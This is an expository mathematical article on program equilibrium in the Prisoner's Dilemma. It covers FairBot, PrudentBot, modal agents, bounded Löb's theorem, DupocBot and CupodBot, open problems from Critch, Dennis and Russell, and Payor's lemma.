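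One could instead see FairBot's generosity towards agents that blindly trust it as "a feature, not a bug". LaVictoire and colleagues grant in a footnote that one might see no great fault in it. Within a single match, though, FairBot would score higher by defecting against such agents. The case for generosity is stronger when other agents care how one treats the trusting.

Let G be an agent that cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves this of FairBot, so G and FairBot cooperate and get 2 each. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so G defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot finds no proof that G cooperates, so it defects too, and both get 1. G is therefore a counterexample to Arbital's description of PrudentBot as dominating FairBot. Whether an agent gains overall by exploiting CooperateBot depends on how many of its opponents resemble CooperateBot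 and how many resemble G.

### Modal agents and their rank

All the agents in this family except CliqueBot decide by checking what PA can prove about the opponent's actions. Barasz and colleagues used this common feature to define a *modal agent* as one whose action is fixed by a formula of provability logic about what its opponent does against it and against simpler modal agents. In the table, p means "the opponent cooperates with this agent", q means "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot", and ⊤ is a sentence that is always true.

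| Agent | Cooperates if and only if | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | 0 |
| Mirror program | ¬□¬p | 0 |
| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | 1 |

More exactly, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank below k and a formula φ such that, for every opponent Z, PA proves

X(Z) = C ↔ φ(Z(X) = C, Z(Y₁) = C, …, Z(Yₙ) = C).

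A rank-0 agent consults no third parties. PrudentBot has rank 1 because it consults DefectBot, which has rank 0. The restriction to lower ranks prevents a regress in which two agents are each defined by how opponents treat the other. Ranks are natural numbers, so every chain of consultations ends. Barasz and colleagues compare the restriction to Russell's theory of types, which uses a similar ordering to block circular definitions in set theory.

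The formula φ must also be *fully modalized*, meaning that every variable in it lies inside a box. An agent may act on what PA proves about its opponent's action, but its formula cannot refer to the action directly. Without this condition, one agent could be defined by the formula p ("copy the opponent") and another by ¬p ("do the opposite"), and some matches would have two consistent outcomes or none, as with van der Hoek and colleagues' coherent outcomes.

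### One outcome for every match

Take two rank-0 agents, X with formula φ and Y with formula χ. X's action depends on Y's through φ, and Y's depends on X's through χ. Substituting one formula into the other gives

X(Y) = C ↔ φ(χ(X(Y) = C)).

The unknown sentence X(Y) = C now appears on both sides of the equivalence. The *modal fixed-point theorem* states that if the unknown appears only inside boxes on the right, some formula ψ that does not contain the unknown satisfies the equivalence, and GL proves this. For example, the equation p ↔ □p, which describes both Henkin's sentence and FairBot's match with itself, has the solution ⊤. The equation p ↔ ¬□p, which describes Gödel's sentence, has the solution ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA.

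The solution is also unique, by a companion theorem. For any formula φ of the required kind, if PA proves both ψ ↔ φ(ψ) and ψ′ ↔ φ(ψ′), then PA proves ψ ↔ ψ′. This gives another way to see why two FairBots cannot both defect. If ⊥ were also a solution of p ↔ □p, PA would prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, which amounts to proving its own consistency.

For agents of higher rank, one first solves the matches with the simpler agents they consult. For instance, PrudentBot's match with itself requires the result of PrudentBot against DefectBot. The rank falls at each step, so the process ends with a formula that contains only ⊥, boxes and ordinary connectives. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ is true, and PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot if and only if □□⊥ is true. Both formulas are false, so both programs defect.

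Modal agents' actions against each other therefore depend only on their formulas. Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent treats any two opponents, modal or not, the same way if PA proves that they act alike against everybody. CliqueBot breaks this rule by defecting against a copy of itself with an added comment, so it is not a modal agent.

The words "that PA proves" matter because a program can always defect, as DefectBot does, without PA being able to prove it. One example is the program that cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. A modal agent that cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent defects would cooperate with DefectBot but defect against this program.

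### Working out a match by hand

Fixed points have a reputation for being hard to compute, but for matches between modal agents a table is enough. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial post on this kind of reasoning, compares the method to truth tables. Instead of rows, it uses *worlds*, which for this purpose one can number 0, 1, 2 and so on. Ordinary connectives work as usual within each world. The box has its own rule:

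> □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every lower world.

World 0 has no lower worlds, so every boxed sentence is true there, even □⊥. This represents the case where PA is inconsistent and proves everything. At world 1, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0, but □□⊥ is still true. This represents the case where PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. At each further world, one more theory in the sequence PA, PA+1, PA+2, … is consistent. Since all of these theories are in fact consistent (assuming, as before, that PA is sound), none of the numbered worlds describes the actual natural numbers. The true outcome of a match is the value the table settles on as the world number increases.

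The value always settles. Once φ is false at some world, □φ is false at every higher one, so a boxed sentence can change only once, from true to false. Since a match involves finitely many boxed sentences, there must be a point where none of them changes from one world to the next. None will change after that, so the calculation can stop there.

The table works out four matches. Each cell gives the action of the first program, then that of the second.

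| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Outcome | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot – FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | 2, 2 |
| FairBot – DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | 1, 1 |
| PrudentBot – CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3, 0 |
| FairBot – mirror program | C, D | D, C | D, C | D, C | D, C | 3, 0 |

When FairBot plays FairBot, each program cooperates at a world if the other cooperates at every lower world. World 0 has no lower worlds, so both cooperate there. Both therefore cooperate at world 1 and, by induction, at every world.

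**FairBot – DefectBot.** FairBot cooperates at world 0, where every sentence counts as provable. From world 1 on, it defects because DefectBot defected at world 0.

**PrudentBot – CooperateBot.** PrudentBot's first box is true at every world. Its second box contains "if PA is consistent, then CooperateBot defects against DefectBot". CooperateBot never defects, so this sentence is true only at world 0, where PA counts as inconsistent. The box is therefore still true at world 1, which has only world 0 below it, and false from world 2 on. PrudentBot cooperates at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from then on, so one can stop evaluating worlds only when the boxed sentences, as well as the actions, have stopped changing.

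**FairBot vs. the mirror program.** The mirror program cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. At world 0 every statement counts as provable, so FairBot cooperates and the mirror program defects. At world 1 a statement counts as provable only if it holds at world 0. FairBot now defects because the mirror program defected at world 0, and the mirror program cooperates because FairBot cooperated there. World 0 remains below every later world, so neither action changes again. Duclaux and colleagues obtain the same outcome when both proof searches have a length limit.

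The world at which a match settles also shows how strong a system must be to prove the outcome. PA proves that two FairBots cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, every match between the agents they define is decidable in PA+n for some n.

Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a Haskell program that computes the outcome for any two reasonably simple modal agents, and Barasz and colleagues used it to check their results. The program evaluates the agents in Kripke worlds, without searching through proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) describes it as efficient enough for tournaments between dozens of agents.

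The program computes what agents with unlimited proof searches would do. Barasz and colleagues expected every agent in their paper to have a finite version for which the same theorems hold, given suitable limits on proof length, but *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem.

### Why PrudentBot consults a third party

One commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls the choice of DefectBot as a test case "a little hacked", since PrudentBot needs to know whether the opponent would defect against PrudentBot itself if PrudentBot defected. Another agrees and adds that assuming exactly one level of consistency seems just as ad hoc, though the definition works as a proof of concept.

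It would be more elegant to drop the third party and base the decision entirely on what the opponent does in the present match. Barasz and colleagues prove that no modal agent can do this and still keep both of PrudentBot's advantages:

**Theorem.** If X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

For the proof, let φ be the formula that defines X. Since X has rank 0, φ has only one variable, which stands for the opponent's cooperation with X.

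1. CooperateBot provably cooperates with X, so PA proves X(CB) = C ↔ φ(⊤).
2. By assumption, PA proves X(FB) = C. By necessitation, PA also proves □[X(FB) = C].
3. By FairBot's definition, □[X(FB) = C] is equivalent to FB(X) = C. So PA proves that FairBot cooperates with X.
4. FairBot's cooperation is now as provable as CooperateBot's, so PA proves X(FB) = C ↔ φ(⊤).
5. From lines 1 and 4, PA proves X(FB) = C ↔ X(CB) = C. Since it proves the left side, it proves the right side too.

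The assumption holds whenever X and FairBot reach mutual cooperation, because FairBot cooperates only after finding a proof that X cooperates with it. A rank-0 agent therefore cannot both cooperate with FairBot and exploit CooperateBot, because its formula would receive the same input from each opponent. PrudentBot can tell them apart because FairBot defects against DefectBot, while CooperateBot cooperates with it.

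The theorem allows some kinds of prudence at rank 0. Let E cooperate if and only if PA+1 proves that the opponent cooperates and PA does not. Its formula, ¬□p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → p), has rank 0 because it does not refer to how the opponent acts against other agents. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, so E defects against it and gets 3. Against its own copy, E defects at world 0 and cooperates from world 1 on, so both copies get 2. E is also unexploitable if PA+1 is sound. As the theorem requires, E does not achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot. Because E cooperates only if a search in PA fails, FairBot cannot prove in PA that E cooperates, and both defect. PrudentBot can cooperate with FairBot because it checks how its opponent acts against DefectBot.

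This result applies only to modal agents, and it leaves open whether DefectBot is the best third party to consult. It does show that PrudentBot needs some information from outside the match.

### Three obstacles to a best modal agent

PrudentBot improves on FairBot against the usual opponents, which suggests looking for an agent that does best against every opponent. No such agent exists among arbitrary programs, because for any program X, somebody can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles even among modal agents, which cannot single out a program by its text.

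**TrollBot** cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Its formula is □q. CooperateBot meets this condition and gets 2 against TrollBot. Any agent that defects against DefectBot, as every unexploitable agent must, gets at most 1 because TrollBot defects against it. TrollBot also defects against its own copy, which is the answer to an exercise on Arbital. TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if □⊥ is true, so it cooperates with itself if and only if □□⊥ is true, and □□⊥ is false.

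TrollBot is an instance of a general theorem. If two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, there is another modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y. This opponent can base its action on what X and Y do in the match where they differ. X then gets at least 2 against it, and Y at most 1. The theorem also holds with X and Y exchanged, so neither agent does at least as well as the other against every opponent. A useful standard of optimality would have to allow for some losses against opponents that punish sensible behaviour.

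**JustBot** cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two programs take the same action against every opponent, but an opponent can treat them differently. For example, a program could check its opponent's text, cooperate with FairBot and defect against everybody else. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates and gets 0, whereas FairBot would have got 2.

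No modal agent can exploit JustBot in this way, because modal agents cannot distinguish it from FairBot. A standard based only on matches between modal agents would therefore rank JustBot, which is exploitable, as equal to FairBot, which is not.

**WaitFairBot** is a family of agents, one for each number K. With □ᴷ for K boxes in a row, its formula is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

The first part is false at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot defects there whatever its opponent does. At any later world n, it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with it at worlds K to n − 1.

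Let X be any modal agent that defects against DefectBot. In that match, X defects at every world from some world n onward. Let K be at least n. X's action at world K depends only on lower worlds, where WaitFairBot acts exactly as DefectBot does, so X defects at world K. This defection makes WaitFairBot's second part false at every higher world, so WaitFairBot never cooperates with X.

A stronger proof system helps X only up to some finite K. A FairBot that searches in PA+5 reaches mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot for K from 0 to 4 and fails for every K from 5 on. CooperateBot succeeds for every K because it cooperates at every world. An agent that defects against DefectBot must, at some world, defect against opponents that have not yet cooperated, and a WaitFairBot with a large enough K starts to cooperate too late for it.

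Barasz and colleagues don't think these obstacles matter much in practice. They consider PrudentBot "good enough" among the modal agents one might expect to meet, which either ignore predictions of others' behaviour, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, or respond to them sensibly, like FairBot. They think nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. That seems right for TrollBot, which rewards agents for letting DefectBot exploit them. It is less clear for G, which punishes agents for exploiting CooperateBot, since people often penalise those who take advantage of trusting people.

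Barasz and colleagues had no formal version of this argument, and they left open whether a natural standard of optimality exists. They suggested looking at slightly richer classes of agents, which might include an agent that cooperates if it can prove both that its opponent is unexploitable and that the opponent cooperates with it. Provability logic cannot express this condition because it quantifies over all possible opponents. They also asked what happens in games with several acceptable outcomes, where natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot would still have to settle on one of them. A later commenter on Arbital's page is more pessimistic about the original question. The commenter thinks the evidence is against any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents, and values them mainly as a way to study and illustrate a few basic concepts of decision theory.

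## FairBot with a limit on proof length

### A search that has to stop

No computer can run the FairBot of the previous sections, because it searches through all proofs, however long. *Bounded FairBot*, written FairBotₖ, gives up at a fixed point. It cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. With □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k characters", its definition is:

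FairBotₖ(X) = C ↔ □ₖ[X(FairBotₖ) = C]

Only finitely many texts have k characters or fewer, so the search always ends. As with FairBot, no opponent can exploit the program if the proof system is sound, whatever k is.

The limit affects how often FairBot cooperates. Ten characters are too few to prove anything about an opponent. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell estimate in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a billion characters fill about 200,000 pages. That is more than enough to prove that a program like CooperateBot always gives the same output.

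Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate with each other if k is large enough, but this is hard to see. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do. All of them at first gave a wrong answer or an invalid argument for the right one. The mistaken argument for defection is that each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and nothing in the code lets either go first. A proof of cooperation would apparently have to show that one copy proves that the other proves that the first proves, and so on. No proof of k characters can contain an endless chain, so both searches should fail and both copies should defect. When Critch, Dennis and Russell later asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science, around 95% predicted defection,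 even after five minutes of discussion in small groups.

Löb's theorem refutes this argument when the searches have no limit, but its proof goes from "φ is provable" to "it is provable that φ is provable" without counting how much longer the second proof is. Critch's contribution was to account for this extra length.

### Löb's theorem with a budget

Fix a proof system S.

**Parametric bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If S proves "for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k)", then there is a number k̂ such that S proves "for every k above k̂, p(k)".

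The system S must be able to represent every computable function, introduce abbreviations within a proof, and write the number k in about log k symbols, as binary notation does. If S could only write k as 0 followed by k successor symbols, any sentence that mentioned FairBotₖ would be longer than k characters, so FairBotₖ could never find a proof of it.

How fast f has to grow depends on how long a proof S needs to verify another proof. Suppose that whenever a sentence has a proof of n characters, S can prove that it does within length E(n). Then f(k) must eventually exceed every constant multiple of E(c log k), for every constant c. If E is linear, f only has to grow faster than log k. If E were exponential, E(c log k) would be a power of k, and f(k) = k would no longer be enough.

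Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ", and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. This implication is provable in S from the code, for all k at once. By the theorem, the two copies therefore cooperate for every k above some k̂.

The proof for f(k) = k follows the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem, with two shorter lengths s and t that also depend on k. If E is linear, s = ∛k and t = √k will do. S proves each of these lines for every sufficiently large k:

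1. ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛψ(k) → p(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies one formula ψ for all k.
2. □ₛψ(k) → (□ₜ□ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k)). By line 1, a proof of ψ(k) and a proof of □ₛψ(k) combine into a proof of p(k). Its length is at most s + t plus a multiple of log k, which is less than k.
3. □ₛψ(k) → □ₜ□ₛψ(k). Confirming a proof of s characters takes at most E(s) characters, which is less than t.
4. □ₛψ(k) → □ₖp(k). From lines 2 and 3.
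5. □ₖp(k) → p(k). The assumption.
6. □ₛψ(k) → p(k). From lines 4 and 5.
7. ψ(k). Line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1.
8. □ₛψ(k). A single proof of fixed length establishes line 7 for all large k. Applying it to one particular k adds about log k characters, so the result is still shorter than s.
9. p(k). From lines 6 and 8.

As line 8 shows, one general proof covers every k, and S only has to fill in the numeral for k. For k = 10¹⁰⁰, that numeral has 333 binary digits, which is negligible next to the limit. The tempting argument wrongly assumes that S needs a new, longer proof for each k.

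### How large the limit must be

The theorem shows that k̂ exists but doesn't give its value. Critch argued informally that E should be linear for proof systems designed for easy checking. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for a specific system, in which E is a polynomial of degree 16. This is enough because the argument only requires confirming proofs whose length is a power of log k, and any fixed power of log k is less than k when k is large enough.

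"Eventually" can mean only at very large k. Even ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is greater than k for every k from 3 to more than 10³². The polynomial is only an upper bound on the work needed for checking, so two bounded FairBots may not need a limit that large. But we can conclude little from the proof, as it stands, about limits a computer could use.

Levine lists as an open problem how many symbols the shortest proof of P can require, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. He writes that an explicit polynomial answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". As a first case, he proposes fixing a system and a coding, establishing "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem", and then using "the repaired cooperation argument" to find an explicit k̂ for two copies of FairBotₖ. In stating the problem, he does not explain what needed repair.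 But the result that two copies cooperate no longer depends on Critch's text alone, because Duclaux and colleagues derived it again for their own system and checked the derivation by computer.

Running time is also a problem, because a program that tries all texts in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof it is looking for. Critch, Dennis and Russell point out that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. A practical program would need good heuristics for finding such proofs when its opponent's code is unfamiliar.

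### Cooperation between different programs

Two players may choose different programs and limits. Suppose FairBotₘ meets an opponent whose limit is n. The sentence FairBotₘ has to prove mentions n, and writing n takes about log₂ n characters. If n is larger than 2ᵐ, the sentence alone exceeds FairBotₘ's limit.

Critch therefore lets the limit on proof length grow with the length of the opponent's code. For an increasing function G, an agent Aₖ is *G-fair* if S proves that Aₖ cooperates whenever its opponent's cooperation has a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If E and G satisfy certain growth conditions, for any two G-fair agents Aₖ and Bₖ there is a threshold r such that Aₘ and Bₙ both cooperate whenever m and n are both above r. If E is linear, for example, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is large enough.

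The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the sentence "for all m and n above k, Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other". If this sentence has a short proof, that proof can be specialised to any pair. Both agents would then find the specialised proof and cooperate, which makes the sentence true.

Two programs can also cooperate when neither is certain to do so. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies of this program both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, they both cooperate with probability at least 0.8, or 0.81 if their random choices are independent.

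Critch also uses bounded FairBots to challenge causal decision theory. Suppose FairBotₘ and FairBotₙ run on computers in separate rooms and print their actions at the same moment. FairBotₘ finishes its proof before FairBotₙ prints anything, so FairBotₙ's output can't affect FairBotₘ's. On purely causal grounds, FairBotₙ should print "defect" and collect 3 instead of 2. Critch replies that no program can get 3 from FairBotₘ, because a program that defects would have had different code, and FairBotₘ would have found no proof that it cooperates. FairBotₘ's action therefore depends on a provable fact about the other program, not on the physical act of printing.

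### Ten open problems

Critch, Dennis and Russell call bounded FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Their CUPOD, "cooperate unless proof of defection", is the mirror program with a limit on proof length. The names in later work are *DupocBot* and *CupodBot*. CupodBot never exploits anyone, since it defects only after proving that its opponent defects. But like two mirror programs without a limit, two CupodBots defect against each other once k is large enough. Critch, Dennis and Russell conclude that institutions about to open their internal rules to each other should first replace CUPOD-like policies with DUPOC-like ones.

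Two more of their programs look for proofs of conditional statements:

- **CIMCIC** cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and otherwise defects.
- **DIMCID** defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates.

Against a copy of itself, CIMCIC's sentence has the form "if p, then p", so it has a short proof and both copies cooperate. CIMCIC and DupocBot also cooperate with each other, by the bounded Löb theorem. Other matches resisted analysis, and three of them are among the ten problems that Critch, Dennis and Russell left open:

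1. Can one prove Löb's theorem without the sentence ψ, by a proof that refers to itself as a whole?
2. Under what conditions will a population that contains DupocBots evolve until all its members are G-fair?
3. Does DupocBot defect against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates? They conjectured that it does.
4. Can two DupocBots with heuristic proof search reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer? They conjectured that they can.
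5. What is the outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC?
6. What is the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID?
7. Is there a version of provability logic that keeps track of the proof length behind each box?
8. Could such a logic extend the Haskell program for modal agents, so that it also computes how long each agent's search must be?
9. Does a bounded PrudentBot exist?
10. Suppose players have a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. Can one build a bounded agent that aims for mutual cooperation, failing that for mutual defection, and encroaches only if it can prove neither?

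Critch, Dennis and Russell could not apply the bounded Löb theorem to the three undecided matches (problems 3, 5 and 6) because they saw no outcome that a proof would bring about.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch, Dennis and Russell rejected a natural argument for problem 3 that relies on symmetry. CupodBot is DupocBot with C and D exchanged, so the argument says that the two should take opposite actions, and that DupocBot must be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. They rejected it because exchanging the letters in both programs does not exchange them inside the proof checker that the programs use. If a system codes C as 0 and D as 1, for instance, a statement about C may have a slightly shorter proof than the corresponding statement about D. With a fixed limit on proof length, a difference of one symbol can decide whether a search succeeds.

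Duclaux and colleagues made the argument work by designing a proof system in which the exchange changes nothing. Their S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant equals 0 and the other 1. The axiom does not specify which is which, and S includes it in both orders. The argument has four steps:

1. **Proofs.** Take any proof in S and exchange the two constants in every line. The logical steps remain valid, the axioms of arithmetic do not contain the constants, and the action axiom turns into its other version. The result is a proof of the exchanged sentence with exactly as many symbols.
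2. **Programs.** Exchange C and D throughout a program's code, including in the sentences it tries to prove. A bare code number for a program contains neither constant, so exchanging them would leave it unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues instead refer to a program by an expression that uses the constants to specify which action goes where. Exchanging the constants in "X plays C against Y" then gives "exchanged X plays D against exchanged Y".
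3. **Searches.** A program's search therefore succeeds exactly when the exchanged program's search succeeds with the same limit. If both programs in a match are exchanged, both actions are exchanged too.
4. **The match.** Suppose DupocBot plays a and CupodBot plays b. Exchanging both programs turns each into the other, so the player who had DupocBot now has CupodBot and plays b. By step 3, that player must also play the opposite of a. So b is the opposite of a.

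Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot gets a payoff of 3 and CupodBot gets 0. The outcome is the same for every k, and also when neither proof search has a limit.

The theorem applies to a system built to be symmetric in the two actions. Without this symmetry, soundness still rules out DupocBot cooperating while CupodBot defects, but the argument no longer rules out mutual cooperation or mutual defection. It would be surprising if the outcome depended on how a programmer happened to code the two actions, but the proof does not exclude this.

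### Why DIMCID always defects

Critch, Dennis and Russell posed DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues refute this by proving that DIMCID defects for any opponent and a large enough limit.

DIMCID defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In formal logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true if DIMCID defects, whatever the opponent does. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be turned, with a few more symbols, into a proof of that statement, and finding that proof makes DIMCID defect. So if "DIMCID defects" has a short enough proof, it is true, and the bounded Löb theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Because this proof doesn't depend on what the opponent does, DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot and gets 3 points.

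CIMCIC does not have this flaw. If there were a short proof that CIMCIC defects, its conditional would also be provable and it would cooperate, so a sound system contains no such proof.

The refutation also settles problem 6. DupocBot cooperates only if it proves that DIMCID cooperates. For large k, DIMCID defects, so DupocBot finds no such proof and defects too.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, using about 159,000 lines of code and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. Language models wrote most of the code over two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove. About 96,000 lines concern a single fact, that S can confirm any of its own proofs with another proof whose length is polynomial in the length of the first. Lean checks every step, so readers don't have to trust the language models, but they do have to accept ten definitions, including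 how to measure a proof and what it means for a program to play an action.

### Proving that a search failed

When DupocBot plays CupodBot, both searches fail at every limit k. CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. DupocBot does defect, but only because its own search fails. S can prove that this search fails, since checking it is a finite calculation, but the proof is always longer than k.

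Another program shows that no sound system can avoid this problem altogether. Suppose A searches for a proof of at most k symbols that A defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If A found a proof, it would cooperate, and the system would have proved something false. So A finds none and defects, which means "A defects" is true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer. A proof that a search failed can be longer than any proof the search considered.

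For other matches, nobody knows whether the proof fits within the limit. *CupodTrollBot* cooperates unless it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot, its search fails, so it cooperates. DupocBot will cooperate too if it can prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates, but that proof must show, in at most k symbols, that a search with the same limit k failed. If such a proof exists, both get 2; otherwise DupocBot gets 3 and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

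Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to the length of consistency proofs. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S cannot prove outright that it is consistent, but it can prove Con(n) for each particular n by a finite check. Any sentence follows from a contradiction in a few more steps, so if S had a short proof of a contradiction, every search with a slightly larger limit would succeed. A few more lines therefore turn a proof that a search with limit k failed into a proof of Con(n) for n just below k. If the first proof fits within k symbols, S proves its own consistency up to about length k in about k symbols.

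Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether S has such short consistency proofs, and they call this the *bounded consistency problem*. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved that a proof of Con(n) needs at least nᵉ symbols for some constant e above 0. This lower bound does not rule out a proof of about n symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues studied 78 pairings among twelve programs, and nine of them, including Problem 5, depend on questions of this kind. If CIMCIC can prove its conditional within the limit, it and CupodBot both cooperate. If it cannot, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither proof fits within the limit, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell had already narrowed the match to these three outcomes. The new result shows what the outcome depends on, but not which one occurs. When Duclaux and colleagues simulate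 populations of programs, they assume that none of the uncertain proofs fits, then repeat the analysis on the opposite assumption.

### A bounded PrudentBot

Problem 9 asks for a program that cooperates if it proves, within length k, both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Such a program is easy to write, and in that sense Duclaux and colleagues answer the question by constructing one, but they cannot determine whether it does what PrudentBot was designed to do.

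DupocBot defects against DefectBot because it searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates and finds none. To cooperate with DupocBot, bounded PrudentBot has to prove that this search fails, which is difficult because its own limit on proof length is no larger than DupocBot's. It has the same difficulty against a copy of itself. The table shows the payoffs for large k, with bounded PrudentBot's first.

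| Opponent | If the uncertain proof does not fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Bounded PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| CupodBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Bounded PrudentBot's outcomes against CooperateBot and DefectBot do not depend on a proof that may exceed the length limit. If the proof needed in the other matches is too long, bounded PrudentBot still exploits CooperateBot but fails to cooperate with DupocBot or with itself, just like an unbounded PrudentBot that uses PA for both searches.

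The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by making its second search in PA+1. A limit on proof length does not itself rule out using a stronger system in this way. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget, which is true in their framework because every program there searches in S. Suppose the second search instead used S plus the axiom that S is consistent. This system can prove in one general argument that DupocBot defects against DefectBot at every limit, because S proves that DefectBot defects and, being consistent, cannot also prove that it cooperates. Applying the argument to a particular k adds only about log k symbols. S can verify that this short proof exists, so only the search for the opponent's cooperation remains, and the bounded Löb theorem should then give mutual cooperation as before. This PrudentBot would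 differ from the one in problem 9, but it would be closer to the original design, and showing that it cooperates with DupocBot would not require solving the bounded consistency problem.

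## Cooperation without Löb's theorem: Payor's lemma and simulation

### A lemma with a six-line proof

The proof that two FairBots cooperate relies on Löb's theorem, whose own proof uses an auxiliary sentence ψ that refers to its own provability. James Payor found a related lemma whose proof needs no such sentence. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies the lemma to groups of agents.

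**Payor's lemma.** If PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

Each line of the proof is a theorem of PA:

1. x → (□x → x). This is true whatever x is, by propositional logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x). Necessitation and distribution on line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x. The assumption.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). Necessitation on line 4.
6. x. From lines 3 and 5.

This proof uses only two rules for the box, necessitation and distribution. Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, points out that Payor's lemma therefore holds even in K, the weakest normal modal logic. The proof of Löb's theorem also needs □φ → □□φ and the diagonal lemma, which supplies ψ.

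Line 4 is the assumption of Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma starts from a stronger assumption and derives line 4 from it, so its proof needs fewer rules. The stronger assumption also limits where the lemma applies. If x means that both agents cooperate, the definitions of two FairBots directly imply □x → x, but they do not imply □(□x → x) → x without further work. Using the lemma therefore requires defining the agents differently.

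### Three agents that check the same sentence

Let A, B and C be the statements that each of three agents cooperates, and let E be the statement that all three do. Suppose each agent cooperates if PA proves "if PA proves E, then E":

- □(□E → E) → A
- □(□E → E) → B
- □(□E → E) → C

Together these give □(□E → E) → E, which is the assumption of Payor's lemma with E in place of x. So PA proves E, and all three agents cooperate. The same argument works for any number of agents.

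Critch also allows the agents to use different proof systems, as long as each extends PA. □E then means that all three systems prove E, and each agent checks whether its own system proves □E → E. This box obeys necessitation and distribution, so the lemma still applies.

Critch interprets □E → E as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Each agent cooperates once it has verified that the group is trustworthy in this sense. A comment on *Comparing Payor & Löb* (Demski, 2025) likens this to an assurance contract, where people pledge money to a project on condition that enough others do. Signing such a contract is easier than donating unconditionally, and the lemma shows that if everyone signs, the project gets its funding.

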